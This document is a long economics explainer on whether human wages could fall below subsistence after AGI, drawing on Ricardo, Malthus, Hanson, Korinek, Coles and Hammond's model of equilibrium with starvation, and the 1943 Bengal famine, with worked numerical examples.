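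AGI could raise the interest rate. If Simon's example included a third method that turned $60 of capital into $100 with no work at all, nobody would lend for less than 67% interest. A firm that still employed people would have to pay $83.33 for its $50 of capital, leaving $16.67 for five hours of work, or $3.33 an hour. More saving would not bring the interest rate down, because the method without workers could absorb any amount of capital at the same return. With Korinek and Suh's values for technology, capital and depreciation, the yearly return on capital after wear and tear works out to about 6% at the start and 40% after full automation.

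The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Caselli and Manning hold constant the rate that full automation would push up.

Trammell gives another version of this mechanism, in which some firms employ people with tools and others use only machines. As the machine-only firms become more productive, investors move money to them and buy fewer tools for people, who then produce less. In Trammell's formula, if capital gets a third of the income in the firms that employ people, the wage halves every time the machine-only firms become four times as productive, so a 36-fold improvement would cut a $60,000 wage to $10,000. The wage would hold steady if the technology that makes workers more productive improved at half the rate. Trammell takes no overall position on wages, but he told Barnett that this diversion of capital might make him the more pessimistic of the two.

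### Will buyers still want people?

So far, buyers have cared only about the product, not who made it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects this to change as machines make ordinary goods cheap. He predicts that spending will shift toward what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human provider, as with teachers, nurses, therapists and performers. He points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

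Imas's main evidence is how people spend as they get richer. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain more than 75% of the historical shift of spending between sectors. In the United States, the richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also ran experiments with art prints, in which being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work by 21%.

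Albrecht (2026) adds in *You are not a horse* that heavy use of software has not displaced workers so far. In the industries that buy the most software, workers get 67% of the value added, compared with 55% in those that buy the least.

Trammell takes the idea seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

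*u* = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human work they consume. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one. But each further doubling of *K* eventually adds almost nothing, so its price collapses. With *L* fixed at 1, human work gets 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10.

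He still thinks the labor share will probably fall toward zero, partly because inventors keep creating new things to want. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because its competitors introduced many new drinks rather than ever more of one. In the formula, new inventions keep raising the 10. Human work would also have to compete for people's time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines offer something much better to do, people may skip the concert even when it is free. Human work would also compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as beaches and historical artifacts.

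In a reply under Imas's essay, Trammell argues that comparing rich and poor households today is misleading. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers still get almost none of total spending, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. Imas answers in the essay that the relational sector is much broader than the arts, and that the occupations he has in mind employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

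That number measures how many people do such work, not how many customers would insist on a person if they had a choice. Most patients have a human nurse because no machine can yet do the job. Imas's experiments come closer to testing that preference, but a taste for unique art prints may not extend to nursing. On this evidence, some demand for human work will likely survive AGI, but its size is very uncertain.

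### How far 4.5% of spending would go

Albrecht tries to put a lower bound on that demand. He assumes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that human labor makes up at least 30% of the cost of what people buy with the remaining 15%. The labor share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on those two percentages, which he has not measured. If the human-intensive part were 5% of spending instead of 15%, the labor share could be as low as 1.5%.

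Suppose the labor share is now 60%, the average worker earns $60,000, and the number of workers stays the same. If output grows tenfold while the labor share falls to 4.5%, total labor income falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45% of today's output, and the average worker earns $45,000. At that share, output would have to grow about 13-fold to keep average earnings at $60,000.

| Labor share | Average pay if output is unchanged | If output grows tenfold | If output grows a hundredfold |
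|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $4,500 | $45,000 | $450,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

How quickly the labor share falls matters as much as where it ends up. At the 18% annual growth that Korinek and Suh's simulations reach after full automation, output takes about 14 years to grow tenfold. If the labor share fell to 4.5% well before then, average pay could stay below $10,000 for years before recovering. The table also assumes that $10,000 will keep buying what Marta needs.

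Some workers could earn far less than the $45,000 average. If five top performers took 90% of the $4.5 million earned by 100 workers, the other 95 would earn about $4,700 each. In his Forethought essay, Trammell raises the possibility that a few top entertainers might account for nearly all the remaining labor income. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for more human services. He finds the outlook less clear, and possibly more worrying, for poorer countries that have built their economies on making standardized goods for rich ones.

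## What happens to wages and prices when machines compete for land and energy?

Investors can build more robots, warehouses and power stations, but not more land. Economists call an input that investment cannot increase a *fixed factor*, and they call the income from owning something scarce *rent*. Before the Industrial Revolution, a shortage of farmland kept most people's pay close to subsistence. Shortages of land, minerals or energy could do the same after AGI, or push pay even lower.

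The older process is named after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. As the philosopher Bostrom (2009) summarizes the argument, when the poor became better off, more of their children survived, the population outgrew the food supply, and most people fell back to subsistence.

Suppose that an estate's yearly harvest, in tons of grain, is 20 times the square root of the number of workers, and that a worker needs one ton a year to live and raise a replacement. With 25 workers, the harvest is 100 tons. One more worker would add about two tons, so each worker earns that much and can support a larger family. With 100 workers, the harvest is 200 tons, but one more would add only about one ton, so pay has fallen to what a worker needs. This is the *Malthusian equilibrium*, in which the workforce has grown until pay just covers the cost of keeping one more worker. The workers get 100 tons and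 the landowner gets the other 100 as rent.

Better technology raises workers' pay only temporarily. If a new plow doubles the harvest, pay rises to two tons, the population grows to 400, and pay falls back to one ton. Korinek writes this kind of economy as *Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*), where *T* is land. The Industrial Revolution ended this pattern because technology began to improve faster than the population grew, and the average return to labor in advanced countries has since risen about 20-fold.

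### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo at first believed that an employer who used machines to save labor in one trade would hire as many people in another. He withdrew that view in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in a new chapter called "On Machinery". Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, think the textile industry probably changed his mind. Cotton had become one of the largest industries in Britain, yet the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades.

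Ricardo imagines a capitalist who owns £7,000 of buildings and tools and pays £13,000 a year in wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, so he recovers the wages and keeps £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can employ only 42% as many people.

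It isn't obvious why Ricardo's capitalist would adopt the machine, since his profit is still £2,000. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, work out what would have to be true for the example to hold. In their version, the machine works only on one quality of land, and not on the poorest land in use. The first farmer to adopt it expects an extra profit, but the landlords then raise the rent and take the gain. If they spend it on goods that only people can make, they create new jobs, and total employment recovers once rents have risen by £8,250 a year. Ricardo also saw that employment depends on what the rich buy, and he thought workers should hope they would hire servants rather than buy furniture.

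He gives another case that is closer to the problem of AGI. A farmer with 100 workers finds that he would get a larger return if the food that supports 50 of them went to horses instead. He replaces those 50 men with horses, which do their work and eat their food. Unless the farm's income grows enough to support both the men and the horses, some people have no work.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machines. He expected employers to introduce them gradually and to save more out of higher real incomes, so that in time they would hire as many people as before. He also thought that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's own workers.

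### Samuelson's robots

Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, proved that Ricardo's result is possible when the number of workers adjusts to keep pay at subsistence. An invention can raise owners' income while the population shrinks and total wages fall by more than the owners gain, so that total output falls. Samuelson used an example with robots to show that this can happen even in an efficient market, which the economist Knut Wicksell had thought impossible.

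The estate shows how this can happen, though its numbers are not Samuelson's. Suppose that robots become available that work exactly as well as people, cost almost nothing to build, and run on fuel made from 0.8 tons of grain a year. The landowner will add robots as long as one more brings in at least 0.8 tons a year, for a total of about 156 workers. No person can earn more than 0.8 tons a year, because a robot would do the same work for that.

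| Tons of grain a year | People only | Robots arrive, people stay | Robots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Robots working | 0 | 56 | 156 |
| Harvest | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Robot fuel | 0 | 45 | 125 |
| Wages | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Rent | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Left for people | 200 | 205 | 125 |

In the last column the harvest is bigger than at the start, but half of it goes into fuel, leaving people 125 tons instead of 200. Their total is lower only because the workers have starved, moved away or had no children. Before that happens, people have 205 tons, more than at the start. The workers are 20 tons short of what they need and the landowner has gained 25, so the landowner could cover the whole shortfall and still be 5 tons better off, but the market provides no incentive to do so.

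Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, conclude that under plausible conditions a government could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort economic decisions, even if machines come to dominate human labor. A tax on land rent is the standard example, because landowners can't respond by supplying less land. One of the usual reasons for tolerating inequality is that high taxes may discourage productive people from working. Trammell adds that full automation would remove this reason, because taxes do not discourage robots from working.

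### When the workers that multiply are machines

Hunger used to put a lower limit on wages. If workers on the estate earned less than one ton, some died or left, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed pay back up to one ton. Once robots can do the work, the lower limit is the upkeep of a robot, which is 0.8 tons. When a worker dies, the landowner runs another robot for that amount, so the remaining workers still earn 0.8 tons.

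Better robot designs can keep lowering that limit, which makes guaranteed subsistence more necessary but also easier to provide. If a robot needs only 0.1 tons of grain, the estate will run 10,000 robots and collect 1,000 tons in rent, while a person can earn a tenth of what they need. Keeping the original 100 people alive would then take 90 tons on top of their wages, or 9% of the rent.

Barnett argues that machines will probably need less than people do, because humans get tired, lose concentration and did not evolve for modern work. A machine that used as much energy as a person would therefore still produce more. Machines can also multiply much faster than people. A reader of Tabarrok's essay on horses estimated that starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

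Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a growth model around this process. Output is

*Y* = *A L*<sup>*α*</sup>*K*<sup>*β*</sup>*M*<sup>*γ*</sup>, with *L* = *H* + *U*,

where *H* is human labor, *U* is machines intelligent enough to replace it, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. While computers are expensive, nobody builds any *U*, and wages rise in line with output per person. Once the machines are worth building, investors buy them until they earn the same return as other computers, and from then on human wages fall as fast as computer prices.

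Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. With his other values, the world economy grows 4.3% a year before the change and 45% a year after it, doubling every 18 months. The machine workforce doubles roughly every 10 months, so output per worker falls even as total output grows. A $60,000 wage that halved every two years would drop below $10,000 in a little over five years.

People in the model can still get richer if they own a constant fraction of all capital, since capital grows with the economy. Wages can also rise if customers insist on human service for some things. Hanson cited a projection that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025. That hasn't happened, but the model's mechanism doesn't depend on the date.

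Nick Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in "Of horses and men", part of his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of that part, human pay settles near the price of machine substitutes if they are cheap, regulation is light and property is secure. That pay may be below subsistence, and capital earns nearly all the income. The summary also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects the rich to employ many personal servants and pay them fairly well. Ricardo hoped for the same thing, but he did not have to consider machines that could do servants' work.

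*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) as two populations in a "Malthusian race". On the estate, people lose that race because their upkeep costs more. They would lose even if they were slightly better workers, as long as their extra output was worth less than their extra upkeep.

### How much does scarce land lower wages?

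Barnett makes the argument with a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *A L*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *L* is labor, including AGI, *K* is capital, *W* is land and *A* is technology. The exponents are the shares of income that go to labor, capital and land in a competitive market. The wage is the marginal product of labor, *aAL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>. If labor and capital both grow by a factor *x* while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *x*<sup>−*c*</sup>.

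If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital multiplies the wage by 1,000<sup>−0.1</sup>, or almost exactly one half. The wage falls much further if investors add AGI workers but no capital for them to use.

| What happens | Change in the wage | A $60,000 wage becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Labor grows 1,000-fold, nothing else changes | −94% | $3,800 |
| Labor and capital grow 1,000-fold | −50% | $30,100 |
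| Labor and capital grow 1,000-fold, technology doubles | about 0 | $60,100 |

The first row corresponds to Barnett's short-term worry that AGI workers could outnumber the equipment they need. Computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would take enormous planning and many permits. The second row corresponds to his long-term worry that even if capital keeps up with the number of AGI workers, land will not.

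With these exponents, scarce land has only a weak effect on wages. Labor and capital would have to grow about 60-million-fold for crowding alone to cut a $60,000 wage to $10,000. If land's share were 0.3, growth of about 400-fold would be enough. Trammell considers it reasonable to ignore natural resources in an economy not too different from today's, because they now receive only a small part of total income. An economy with thousands of times as many workers might be different enough for that share to rise, but nobody has measured how it would change.

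Better technology can also more than offset the scarcity of land, as it has for two centuries. Barnett thinks this could continue for many years after AGI, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point innovation must slow down, and adding more machines will then lower wages. This argument is convincing about the very long run but has little bearing on this century. An economy near the limits of physics would also be so rich that a tiny share of it could support everyone.

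Barnett gives a 1-in-3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2-in-3 chance that they will within 100 years. These are his own guesses, and they take into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer people. The odds are about wages, not starvation. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, although he warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

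Much of the published disagreement is about which conditions will hold. Trammell concludes that if technology improves equally for all uses of capital, wages reliably fall only when machines are close substitutes for people and doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions and that he finds them fairly plausible. *Wages under superintelligence* does not rely on a shortage of land. It takes Trammell's point about capital moving away from workers to the extreme case, where people can afford no tools and earn only what they can make with their bare hands.

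### A fixed factor in the race with automation

In Korinek and Suh's most hopeful scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and wages keep growing. But if production also requires an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, and that input receives 10% of output, they find that wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

People out-earn machines in the main model only while the number of machines per person, *K*/*L*, stays above *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*), where *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Investors can keep it there by building machines fast enough. But when another input is fixed, each additional machine has less of that input to work with and earns less, so investors eventually stop at *K*\* machines. As automation continues and *Φ* approaches one, *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*) grows without limit and must overtake *K*\*/*L*. Korinek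 and Suh state in Proposition 10 that this happens within a finite time whenever *Φ* approaches one, even if some hard tasks always remain.

From then on, a person earns the same as a machine that does the same work, which is just enough to cover the machine's wear and the interest on its price. With Korinek and Suh's values of 10% a year for wear and 4% for interest, someone whose work a $50,000 robot could do would earn 14% of its price, or $7,000 a year. A one-time improvement in technology would raise that wage only temporarily, because investors would build more robots until the return fell back to 14%. The better plow on the estate increased the number of people in the same way.

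The result is stark partly because the model leaves out continuing technical progress and jobs that customers or lawmakers reserve for people, and because it assumes machines will eventually be able to do nearly every task. Trammell and Korinek consider the same kind of limit and reach a milder conclusion, that AI could cause very fast growth for some time before a shortage of land or energy stopped it.

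### What happens to the price of subsistence

A lower wage is less of a problem if food and housing become cheaper too. Suppose that $1,500 of Marta's $10,000 pays for land and energy, and the other $8,500 for everything else that goes into her food, room, heating and medicine. If robots cut that $8,500 by 80%, to $1,700, and land and energy prices stay the same, she needs only $3,200 a year, which her $6,000 wage more than covers. If land and energy instead become five times as expensive, she needs $9,200, and at ten times, $16,700. Automation makes subsistence cheaper for her unless land and energy become more than about 5.5 times as expensive.

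Ricardo wrote that higher food prices raised wages, since employers had to keep their workers alive, and that higher wages then encouraged employers to buy machines. Once machines can do all the work, higher food prices no longer raise wages. If Marta's groceries double in price, the warehouse has no reason to pay her more, because it can use a robot that doesn't need food.

Barnett describes how a large enough population of AGIs could raise the price of food. Land can hold computers as well as crops, so the AGIs could bid up its price until a person's wage no longer bought enough to eat. A rough calculation, based on round assumptions rather than measurements, shows why machines could outbid people. If half an acre of cropland feeds one person, and solar panels produce 300,000 kilowatt-hours per acre each year, panels on that half acre would produce 150,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A person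 on 2,400 calories a day eats the equivalent of about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If a robot that does one person's work draws one kilowatt around the clock, the half acre can feed one person or run about 17 robots.

The rent this adds to the price of food depends on the value of the electricity. If each kilowatt-hour sells for one cent more than it costs to produce, a solar company can pay up to $1,500 a year for the half acre, and a farmer must match that to grow Marta's food there. With a seven-cent margin, the company can pay up to $10,500 a year, which is more than Marta's entire reservation need today.

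Solar panels need neither good soil nor rain, so as long as suitable desert is cheap, a solar company has little reason to pay much more for a wheat field, except to save on power lines. Farmland would become very expensive only after machines had used up most of the land that is useless for crops, which is a long way off. Energy could become scarce sooner, because homes and data centers can draw on the same power stations. Unlike a payment fixed in dollars, a stake in land or power generation would pay more as its owner's living costs rose, though probably not by exactly the same amount.

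### More heirs for the same stake

A stake that is large enough for one generation may be too small for the next. Suppose that everyone in Marta's town owns $250,000 of shares that return 4% a year after inflation, or $10,000. They spend all of that income, and each couple divides its two stakes equally among its children. If every couple has two children, each child inherits $250,000, but if every couple has three, the stake shrinks by a third every generation.

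| Generation | Stake per person | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| First | $250,000 | $10,000 |
| Second | $166,700 | $6,700 |
| Third | $111,100 | $4,400 |
| Sixth | $32,900 | $1,300 |

After *g* generations with *n* children per couple, a stake *S* becomes *S*(2/*n*)<sup>*g*</sup> per heir. Families can keep each heir's stake from shrinking by saving. With three children per couple and 30-year generations, the number of heirs grows by almost 1.4% a year, so the family must reinvest that much of its 4% return. Each person in the first generation would then need about $380,000, instead of $250,000, to have $10,000 a year left to spend.

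Such losses hardly matter while the economy grows as fast as in Hanson's model, because any diversified stake grows far faster than the number of heirs. The losses become serious once scarce land or energy stops growth. Even slow population growth is then enough to return people to subsistence, as it was in Malthus's time.

A common fund that gives every newborn a full share would protect a family's third child, but it would also spread the cost of that child over everyone. Bostrom argues that if newcomers draw on a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run out, because the groups that reproduce most make up more and more of the total. Parents who must endow their children from their own wealth have a reason to stop having children sooner, but if they don't, the children will have too little.

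The problem would be far worse if the law gave a share to digital minds, such as AIs or simulations of human brains. If a program and all its copies each made one new copy a month, one claim would become 4,096 within a year. A common fund could remain solvent only if it limited new claims or made whoever created a copy pay for that copy's share.

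## What does a market do with people who cannot afford to live?

Suppose Marta's savings have run out, her brother has stopped sending money, and her wage covers only part of what she needs. Nobody has cheated her, and every market she buys or sells in is competitive. The standard theory of competitive markets doesn't cover what happens to her next, because the economists who built it assumed that nobody is in her position.

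### The survival assumption

In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow, Gerard Debreu, Lionel McKenzie and others proved that, under fairly general conditions, a competitive economy has an equilibrium, a set of prices at which everyone gets the best they can afford and no good is in short supply. One of the conditions is the *survival assumption*, that everyone could stay alive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade, everyone in these models survives.

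The assumption holds for a peasant with enough land to grow her own food, but not for Marta, who could not live for long on what she can make in a rented room. Sen (1981) writes in *Poverty and Famines* that it does not hold for most people in modern societies. An industrial worker has only labor to sell, and even a factory owner has to trade for food unless he keeps a large stock of it.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested a "hard-boiled" alternative in 1957, in which people with too few resources starve at once and the rest go on trading. Coles and Hammond (1993) found no earlier work that developed this idea, so they did so in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*. They treat survival as an extra good with a price of zero, which people give up only if they can't afford enough food. People who will die still sell whatever they own and eat what the money buys. The model assumes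 a very large population, so the share of survivors can vary smoothly even though each person either lives or dies.

Most of the standard theorems hold without the survival assumption. An equilibrium still exists as long as people's needs differ enough that hardly anyone is exactly on the edge of survival, and a few technical conditions hold. The equilibrium is still *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, but some people may starve in it.

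### A village with enough food

Coles and Hammond's main example is a farming economy, which they describe in symbols. With numbers filled in, it might be a village of 100 people. Each person needs 1 unit of food to live and can do up to 2 units of work. Growing 1 unit of food takes 1 unit of work and 1 unit of land. The village has 120 units of land. Fifty people own 2.4 units each, and the other 50 own none.

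The land can produce 120 units of food, which is enough for everyone with 20 to spare. But the harvest needs only 120 units of work, and the villagers can offer 200. The owners can do 100 units themselves, which leaves 20 units, enough to employ ten landless people full time. Fifty landless people compete for those ten jobs, so the wage falls to 0.5 units of food per unit of work. At that wage, a landless person who works full time earns exactly 1 unit of food. The wage can't go any lower, because landless workers couldn't survive on less and the farms need workers.

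Ten of the landless therefore work and live, and the other 40 starve. Each owner earns 1 unit of food by working and 1.2 units in rent, and eats 2.2. In general, the share of the population that starves in this case is

1 − *λT*/(*hτ*),

where *λ* and *τ* are the work and land needed per unit of food, *T* is the land per head, and *h* is the most work a person can do. Here that is 1 − (1 × 1.2)/(2 × 1), or 40%.

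This is a *compensated* equilibrium, which is slightly weaker than the ordinary kind. All 50 landless people could live on the going wage if someone hired them, but luck alone determines which ten find work and which 40 don't.

The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because the villagers eat the whole harvest and one more person can live only if someone else eats less. Saving all 40 would take 0.8 units from each owner. The owners would still have 1.4 units each, well above subsistence, but they would be worse off, so the change would not be a Pareto improvement. Coles and Hammond quote the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the hidden hand will always do its work, "but it may work by strangulation." They conclude that starvation need not be a market failure in the economist's usual sense, like a monopoly or pollution. Making the village's markets more competitive would not save anyone.

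### Why the starving cannot walk away with a better deal

Economists say that a group *blocks* a market outcome if its members could all do better by leaving the market and trading only with each other, using what they own. The 50 landless villagers have 100 units of work between them but no land, so on their own they would grow nothing.

Landless people could try to recruit some owners. Five owners have 12 units of land, which need 12 units of work. The owners do ten units themselves and hire one landless person to do the other two. After feeding that person, they have 11 units of food left, or 2.2 each. This is what they had before, so no owner gains by joining, and any who agreed to feed a second landless person would end up with less. Coles and Hammond prove that no group can block an ordinary equilibrium in their model, whether or not people starve in it.

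They also give a condition under which everyone survives. Roughly, every group of people must be able to add more to the economy than it takes to keep them alive. The landless in the village don't meet this condition, since another landless person would eat 1 unit of food and add nothing to the harvest. This is a precise form of the worry that people whose labor is worthless have nothing to bargain with. But the model covers only peaceful exits with one's own property, so it leaves out theft, revolt and voting.

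### When the farms need less work

The model represents automation as a fall in *λ*, the work needed per unit of food. The figures below follow from Coles and Hammond's formulas, with the same 100 people and 120 units of land throughout.

| Work per unit of food | Harvest | Wage per unit of work | Landless who live (of 50) | Each owner eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 111 | 0.56 | 50 | 1.11 |
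| 1.0 | 120 | 0.50 | 10 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.2, with land yielding twice as much | 240 | 0 | 0 | 4.80 |

In the first row, farming takes so much labor that the village can't work all the land even when everyone farms. Land is therefore free, the whole harvest goes to wages, and everyone eats the same. When better tools cut the work per unit of food from 1.8 to 1.0, the harvest rises by 8% but 40 people starve.

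When the work needed falls below about 0.83, the owners can farm all the land alone, and the wage drops from 0.5 to zero. It had stayed at 0.5 because the farms needed at least some workers who lived on their wages and could not survive on less. Owners can live on rent, so they can survive at any wage. Robots had the same effect on the grain estate, where they could work for less than a person needed to eat.

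At 0.2, the ten landless people who still had jobs lose them and starve too, although the harvest is the same as before. This is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, since no landless person can afford food at a zero wage. In the last row, which is the closest to an economy of abundance, the village has 2.4 times as much food as it needs, and half of its people still get none.

The last row also depends on there being only one good. Real owners with 4.8 units of food each might spend some of it on human services, as Ricardo hoped, and the people they chose to hire would survive.

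### Land, cash or cheaper food

If the land were divided equally, everyone would survive. Each person could use their 1.2 units of land and their own work to grow 1.2 units of food without needing to trade, so the survival assumption would hold again.

A tax on rent can do the same without transferring any land. Suppose the government promises everyone 1 unit of food. Nobody then needs a wage to live, so 100 people offer 200 units of work. The farms need only 120, so the wage falls to zero and the whole harvest becomes rent. The government takes 100 of the 120 units, a tax of 83%, and divides them equally among everyone. The landless eat 1 unit each, while the owners each keep 0.4 units of their rent and eat 1.4. The government could also buy the food and hand it out, with the same result.

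The rent tax requires nothing from the landless, so it works equally well when *λ* is 0.2. A tax on wages would raise no money in either case. When *λ* is 1, some landless people must work for nothing, which is unrealistic. Coles and Hammond's villagers don't mind because they have no other use for their time. But Coles and Hammond report essentially the same results from another model, in which people choose how much to work.

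| | Landless who live (of 50) | Each of them eats | Each owner eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Equal shares of land | 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 83% rent tax, 1 unit paid to everyone | 50 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 56% rent tax, half a unit paid to everyone | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Food subsidy | 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The fourth row is again a calculation from their model, with *λ* at 1. A payment of half a unit saves nobody. It lets a landless person live on a wage of 0.25, so competition pushes the wage down to 0.25, and the farms still need only ten landless workers. The other 40 die because they have only the half unit to live on.

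Small stakes have a similar effect. Suppose each owner gives up 0.2 units of land, and 20 of the landless get half a unit each. These smallholders can live on a wage of a third of a unit of food, and competition for jobs pushes the wage down to that level. Ten of them find work and live. The other ten starve, as do the 30 people who still have no land and cannot live on the new wage. The death toll is still 40, although the stakes have partly changed who dies. A full unit of land would keep its owner alive at any wage.

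In practice, employers usually hire more people when wages fall, and some people need less than others, so a partial payment would save some lives. But once labor is worth nothing, wages can't make up the difference, and a payment of half of subsistence won't be enough to live on for anyone who has no other income.

The food subsidy fails for a different reason. Suppose a unit of food costs $1, and a unit of work and a unit of land each earn 50 cents. The government pays half the price of all food and covers the cost with a tax on rent. The harvest can't grow, because there is no more land, so buyers bid for the same 120 units. The price rises to $2, of which buyers still pay $1. Workers still get 50 cents, and rent rises to $1.50. To raise the $120 that the subsidy costs, the government must tax $1 of the rent on each of the 120 units of land, which leaves the owners with 50 cents. Everybody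 has as much money and pays as much for food as before, so the same number of people starve.

This result depends on land and work being used in fixed proportions. In the village, a unit of land yields one unit of food however many people weed it. If more workers could get a little more food from the same field, a farmer who received $2 per unit and still paid 50 cents for work would hire people who had not been worth hiring before, and some of the 40 would have jobs. After AGI, a subsidy might still do little for workers, because the farmer could respond to the higher price by running more robots.

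Coles and Hammond doubt that private charity can replace their rent tax, since each donor can leave the giving to others. The tax resembles the public dividends that people now propose for AI, but owners whose food would fall from 2.2 units to 1.4 have a reason to vote against it.

### Bengal in 1943

The Bengal famine of 1943 is the best-known case of people starving while others around them had food. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, but Sen calculates that the inquiry's method gives about three million. Many people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was guarding.

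Sen explains the famine through exchange entitlements. In a simple case, the most food a person can get is

*F* = *q* × *p*/*p*<sub>f</sub>,

where *q* is the amount they have to sell, *p* is its price, and *p*<sub>f</sub> is the price of food. People can starve because they have less to sell or because what they have buys less food. Some Bengali fishermen lost their livelihoods when the authorities removed boats from the coastal districts to keep them from the Japanese army. Farm laborers could work as well as before, but their work bought much less rice.

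Around Bolpur, in western Bengal, a day's farm work bought about five pounds of rice in December 1941. By May 1943 the daily wage had risen 35%, but the price of rice was more than five times as high, so a day's work bought only a little over a pound, 24% of the earlier amount. Barbers did worse, as a haircut that summer bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought before.

Sen argues that the amount of food can't explain this collapse. By his estimate, the rice supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After he adds wheat and allows for population growth, food per head comes out about 9% higher than in 1941.

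Sen puts more weight on who had the money to buy food. The government paid for wartime construction and military supplies partly by printing money, and the people who did this work could pay more for rice. In Calcutta, official schemes supplied food to more than a million employees and their families. Most farm laborers had no part in the boom but still had to pay the higher prices. He also blames panic buying, hoarding by traders and farmers, and a ban on moving grain between provinces.

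The data on who became destitute match this account. A survey found that 4.6% of farm laborers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 9.6% of fishing families and 1.3% of peasants and sharecroppers. In five villages of the Faridpur district, 52% of laborers' families became destitute, and most of those families died out. A sharecropper could be as poor as a laborer in a normal year, but he was paid in rice he could eat, which protected him in a way that a fixed money wage did not.

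### Was there enough rice?

Historians still disagree about whether Bengal was short of food in 1943. Ó Gráda's *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (2010) takes its title from the official claim that May that there was enough. He thinks the claim was false and that the people in charge knew it.

Even in a good year, Bengal's harvest supplied only about a pound of rice a day, less than 2,000 calories, for each adult man or equivalent. A cyclone and a fungal disease then damaged the crop harvested at the end of 1942. In February 1943 a provincial minister estimated that production would be 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. A leading merchant thought the shortfall was only one million tons. Ó Gráda doesn't think anyone can now settle how large the shortfall was.

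Searches in 1943 found very little surplus rice, which is evidence that people were not hiding large stocks. In June, thirty thousand temporary workers helped search the countryside, and in August 2,850 officers checked 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah in two days. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice. Peasants were also selling their land on a huge scale, which suggests that many people who grew rice were short of it too. When a good new crop arrived at the end of the year, prices fell less than they should have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks.

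Ó Gráda blames wartime priorities above all. The war cabinet in London offered no more than 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and a "token shipment" of 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, and later decided it could not divert ships to bring more grain before the next Indian harvest. He argues that in peacetime Bengal could have coped with the shortfall.

His evidence against large secret hoards is strong, but it weakens the rest of Sen's account less. Wartime spending could have raised the price of rice even without hoarding. Sen's supply figures are less secure, because they rest on crop estimates that statisticians had criticized for years, and nobody had data on the stocks left over from earlier harvests. The high death toll among laborers doesn't settle whether there was a real shortage, because a shortage would also have raised the price of rice and hurt laborers most. Sen himself says that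 a shortage can starve people by reducing what they can buy.

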